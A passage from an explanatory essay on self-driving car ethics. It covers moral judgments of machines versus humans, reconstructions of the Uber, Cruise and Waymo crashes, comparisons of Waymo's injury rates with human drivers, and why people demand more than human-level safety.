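Training a car on judgments about human drivers also assumes that people want both to behave the same way. In 2015 Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues tested this with a trolley case in a coal mine. A runaway train would kill four miners unless someone switched it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Some participants read about a human repairman and others about a repair robot. Participants expected the robot to throw the switch more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

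César Hidalgo and colleagues later compared how people react to humans and machines in dozens of scenarios. They reported in 2021 that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. In the North Carolina model, that would mean giving A less weight and C more when the driver is a machine.

Blame also depends on how much of a mind people think a machine has. In an experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 101 participants read about a harmful act by an AI system. Those led to see more of a mind in the system held it more responsible and its company less responsible. The effects were small, and both reached the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers used one-sided tests. If the finding holds up, a manufacturer could reduce its share of the blame by making its cars seem more like they have minds.

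Garcia and colleagues also found that participants agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whether a person or an AI had written them, perhaps partly because participants attributed answers they disliked to AI.

Blind judging removes this prejudice, but it may also hide relevant information. Judges in a blind test treat every action as a person's, so they may excuse an action as a split-second reaction when they would reasonably reject it if they knew a programmer had planned it. Regulators could have judges rate the same actions twice, first without knowing whether a person or a machine chose them and then knowing, and ask them to explain any change.

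### A fraction of a second

Even a language model that passed all of these tests would only have answered written questions, which supply facts that a car has to estimate from its sensors. According to LaCroix, the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object as she walked her bicycle across the road. Better moral judgment would not have helped, because the car had not established that it was about to hit a person.

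A large language model may also need several seconds to write an answer, which is far too long in an emergency. It could still help before any crash, for example by suggesting weights for the cost function or by looking for simulated crashes in which the car behaves badly. In that case, a good result in a moral test would be some evidence that people would accept the policy after thinking about it, but no evidence that the car carried out the policy correctly or estimated risks accurately.

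Testing the car itself would require comparing actions. Researchers could put human drivers and the car's software through the same simulated emergencies and show judges a reconstruction of each path. LaCroix and Luccioni warn that comparisons between people and machines often mean little because the conditions differ. The test's designers would therefore have to decide what counts as the same conditions. If the car could use its radar and faster reactions, it would often stop in time, and the judges would have no moral choice to compare. If the designers slowed its reactions to human speed, they would learn how it chooses under that handicap, but not how it behaves on the road.

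Testers could instead give the car and the human drivers only emergencies in which even the car cannot avoid harm. The human drivers would still differ from one another, and some would freeze. The judges might rate a car that simply braked in its lane as highly as most of them. That would support braking as a default, but it would not show that the car could recognise the rare case in which it should swerve.

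## What crash records show about dilemmas and about human drivers

The importance of a car's ability to recognise a dilemma depends on how often dilemmas occur. Crash databases have no category for unavoidable-harm dilemmas, so nobody can count them directly, but reconstructions of fatal crashes can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Crash records are more informative about how often self-driving cars hurt people, because the cars have now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers.

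### How many fatal crashes could have been dilemmas?

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The crashes occurred over ten years around Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*, the researchers ran 91 simulations of 72 crashes because they tested the software in both roles when two vehicles had collided.

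When the software replaced the driver who created the danger, for instance by failing to give way, it avoided every crash and never had to brake or swerve urgently. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of the crashes.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers the simulations in which the Waymo car had to take urgent action. It excludes cases where another vehicle hit the car from behind, since no braking or steering would have helped. The car avoided a collision in 12 of the remaining 16 conflicts. At most four of the 91 simulations, or about 4%, could therefore have been dilemmas. In the rest, the car either had a path that hurt nobody or was hit from behind.

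The true share could be lower than 4%, because a car that hits something may have overlooked a harmless path. But it could be higher in a crowded city centre than in an Arizona suburb. A reconstruction built around the vehicles that collided may also leave out people on the pavement, whose presence could turn an easy swerve into a dilemma. And people caused these crashes, so the sample cannot include new kinds of crash that self-driving cars cause.

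### What drivers are doing at the moment of impact

If dilemmas are rare, there are few recorded cases of human drivers choosing between victims. The data also suggest that many drivers do very little before a crash. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the reports that companies must file about automated car crashes with a national sample of crashes that American police recorded between 2021 and 2024. Jang used a language model to assign each company-reported crash to a standard type based on the company's description, then calculated how often the car had already stopped at impact.

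| Type of crash | Driverless cars that had stopped | Human-driven vehicles that had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at a junction | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| One vehicle turning into another's path | 41.7% | 5.4% |
| Rear-end collision | 52.1% | 64.6% |

Except in rear-end collisions, human-driven vehicles were nearly always still moving at impact. The figures do not show which drivers braked too late and which did nothing, or how many of the driverless cars had stopped because of the danger. They are consistent with the rule that a car should brake by default.

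Some drivers were unable to make a considered choice. Police recorded many of the drivers in the fatal Chandler crashes as impaired, and the researchers suspect that others were drowsy or distracted. Software that copied what people do in the last second would often copy their inattention, which is another reason to prefer the judgements people make when calm.

### Tempe: a person the software could not classify

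The best-known crashes of automated cars also did not involve a choice between victims. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety operator, who was not watching the road. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the federal investigation, which found that the car's sensors detected something about six seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her and so never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her.

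At 65 km/h, a car covers about 108 metres in six seconds and can stop in about 20 metres on a dry road, so this one had plenty of room to stop without endangering anyone else. The perception system failed first, and then the planning system did too, because a cautious planner would have slowed down for an object it could not identify. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. If anyone made a moral choice, it was Uber, when it decided before the test began what risks to accept.

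The crash also shows a risk in having cars compare victims. A car can brake for an object it cannot identify, but if it chooses whom to hit based on classifications that keep changing, its choice could keep changing too.

### San Francisco: the danger of a sensible default

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the dragging probably injured her further. Later that month, Cruise stopped running its cars without drivers.

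The first impact comes closest to a crash that no software could have prevented, but the car could have avoided the dragging by staying where it was. Engineers who investigated for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the crash for a collision with the side of the car. Because of that perception error, the planner followed a rule that makes sense after a minor bump and tried to get out of traffic. Arizona's requirement that a car reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure relies on the same idea, but pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly identified what it hit.

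### Santa Monica: how fast to pass a school

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents, the car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty, and the girl was crossing in the middle of the block (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car was doing less than 6 mph when it hit her. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that her injuries were minor and that Waymo said the car was going about 17 mph when she appeared.

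Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. With the same braking, a car going 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her. Santa Monica Next argues that a school-zone limit of 15 mph had applied moments earlier, although the NTSB places the crash on a stretch with a 25 mph limit.

The car seems to have reacted well once it could see her, so the main issue is planning. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety agency, opened an investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious in those conditions, according to EVMagz (2026). Choosing a speed past a school is a moral choice, because driving more slowly protects children and slightly delays passengers. It is the kind of everyday decision that Himmelreich wanted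 ethicists to study.

### A driver who never looks away

A car can only be called slow or careless in comparison with some other driver. For the follow-up study of the Chandler crashes, Waymo built a computer model of a sober person who is always looking at the danger. Waymo calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and accepts that no real driver is so consistent. The comparison works as follows:

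1. The simulation runs with Waymo's software in control until another road user does something unexpected.
2. In one version the software responds. In the other, the model driver takes over at the same speed and in the same position.
3. The model's reaction time depends on how the danger develops, because people react faster to some situations than to others. It then brakes or steers as an attentive person would.
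4. The researchers compare the risk of serious injury in the two versions.

In the 16 conflicts, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the model driver avoided 10. The model driver also made five of its other six collisions less severe. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model driver reduced it by 84%.

Most of the benefit therefore came from paying attention, which a good human driver can also do. The software still left less than half as much risk as the model, 7% compared with 16%. But their results differed by only two collisions out of 16, and the same company built both and ran the test.

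The model driver also starts at Waymo's speed and position, so the test measures only reactions. This probably makes human drivers in general look better than they are, since some would have been driving too fast. In Santa Monica, the test would miss the main issue, the car's speed as it entered the street, because the model would have entered at the same 17 mph. A model like this could represent the competent and careful driver in the UN rules, but it predicts only when and how hard people brake or steer, and doesn't predict whom they would spare.

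### Waymo's injury record

Crash rates on real roads reflect drivers' speed and caution as well as their reactions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) was the first peer-reviewed comparison large enough to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars were in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions 96% less often than human drivers were (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). Their crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 types of crash.

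Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

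These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 58. Three is few enough that chance could have changed the result. The 95% limits for that count are about 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85 to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, and the same method gives a reduction of 79 to 85%. These ranges allow for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

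The benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas companies have to report every one. If Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

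Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the city. Its injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. None of these cities has much snow, and the comparison is weak evidence for how Waymo would do in a new city with different roads and weather.

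### An outside check

Teoh and colleagues work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They used this method instead of Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. About 22% of the crashes met their standard, including doubtful cases.

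Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60 to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The researchers still needed Waymo's own mileage figures because American law does not require companies to publish them. Most companies do not, so the results cannot be extended to them.

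The two analyses agree about injuries but differ about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes there, whereas Waymo's injury figures show its largest advantage in that city. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the 35% figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but based on only two crashes.

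Jang's study does not need mileage data, so it can include every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether self-driving cars crash less often, only whether they crash differently. In the more serious rear-end collisions, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit it from behind. The ratio was similar, though much less certain, when Jang left out the company with the most crashes. The ratio could also be low because the cars brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars, which makes that explanation less likely, although the estimate was imprecise.

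### Empty cars and missing deaths

Waymo's cars also have an advantage unrelated to how well they drive, because about half of those in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt. Jang estimated this effect among the more serious driverless crashes of all companies. Someone was injured in 13.8% of crashes when the driverless car was empty and 43.8% when it was occupied, compared with 65.6% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven crashes.

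Jang's overall figure for driverless cars was 28.1%, so by a rough estimate, injuries might have been 43.8 ÷ 28.1, or about 1.56, times as common if every car had carried someone. Applying this ratio to Waymo's latest figures would raise its injury rate from 0.67 to 1.05 per million miles, which is still 72% below the human benchmark. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deploy are also 82% less frequent. Empty cars therefore explain part of the difference but not most of it.

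Deaths are too rare for a separate comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in their data. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1.1 on average over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have had none about a third of the time. At the same rate, the expected number over 271.3 million miles is about six. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to report deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

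### Has the risk moved onto other people?

Patrick Lin worried that total harm could fall while more cyclists died. Waymo's figures by crash type provide a partial check on this. The table covers crashes that injured at least one person.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
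| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's cars had 88% fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than expected of human drivers, and about 81% fewer crashes of all other kinds, so their safety gains have not come at the expense of these road users. Rear-end collisions showed the smallest improvement, making up about a sixth of the crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's.

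In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes and has a confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Companies also have to report very minor contact with cyclists, which would make the cars look worse. Waymo's larger and more recent data are better evidence about cyclists, although no outside group has yet checked them by type of victim.

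A fall in injuries in every group does not prove that a car shares risk fairly. If a different cost function would have cut cyclists' injuries by 95% while only slightly raising the risk to passengers, cyclists might still have reason to complain, but the crash record would not show that alternative.

Crash totals can also miss dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had changed its software to stop the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, but International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) says reports of violations continued. Passing a bus when no child is crossing does not change the injury rate, so a rare error that endangers mainly children could continue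 for a long time before it affected an average over millions of miles.

### Why people want more than human-level safety

Even a good average safety record may not persuade people to accept self-driving cars. *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, reports three studies with 4,566 participants and identifies two biases that help explain why. People distrust decisions by software even when it performs better than a person, and most people believe they drive better than average. A car that is as safe as the average driver therefore seems to them less safe than driving themselves. The researchers found that people would want extremely safe cars before switching to them, and that these biases were hard to overcome.

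The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks people die because of this demand. His *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that turned off traffic lights across a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions to wait for remote staff to confirm what they should do. Videos of the stranded cars spread online, and a city official called for a hearing. Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and few of those deaths attract similar attention. Slotkin calls this a double standard that delays a technology that could prevent many of those deaths.

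The argument is strong where the cars are already much safer. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that introducing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But counting only crashes would be a mistake, because a car that stops at a dark junction can block an ambulance. It was therefore reasonable to request the hearing, even though nobody had been hurt.

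Wanting a car to be safer than average can be reasonable rather than biased. Suppose drunk and reckless drivers cover 5% of all miles but cause 40% of crashes. Everyone else then causes 60% of crashes over 95% of the miles, so their crash rate is about 63% of the average. A car that was 30% safer than average would still crash more often than they do, so they could sensibly refuse to ride in it. They would have less reason to refuse a car that was 82% safer, if it was also that safe where they lived.

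Teoh and colleagues argue that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a car safe, because the human figures include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". A pedestrian who never chose to share the road with these cars may reasonably expect them to avoid any crash that an attentive driver would avoid.

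### What a good record leaves undecided

A car that prevents most crashes will also face fewer dilemmas per mile, but dilemmas can be very rare for each car and still happen regularly across the country. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If self-driving cars covered all of that distance at Waymo's current rate, they would be involved in injury crashes about 2.1 million times a year. Even if only one in 10,000 of these were a dilemma, there would be more than 200 dilemmas a year. This estimate is rough, because the one-in-10,000 share is a guess and so is the assumption that city crash rates apply to the whole country.

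Crash records therefore weaken the objection that people disagree about how self-driving cars should handle dilemmas. If the cars prevent hundreds of injuries for every dilemma they face, that disagreement is a poor reason to keep them off the road. But we can't tell from crash records what the cars should do in a dilemma. Two companies could have identical injury rates even if one programmed its cars to protect passengers first and the other programmed its cars to protect pedestrians first. Companies still need a rule for dilemmas, just as a hospital with an excellent survival rate still needs a rule for deciding which of two patients gets the only available liver.

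The choice between protecting a passenger and protecting a pedestrian is becoming easier, though, because many self-driving cars travel empty. If the car in Millar's tunnel is empty and nobody is near the wall, it can hit the wall instead of the child without hurting anyone.
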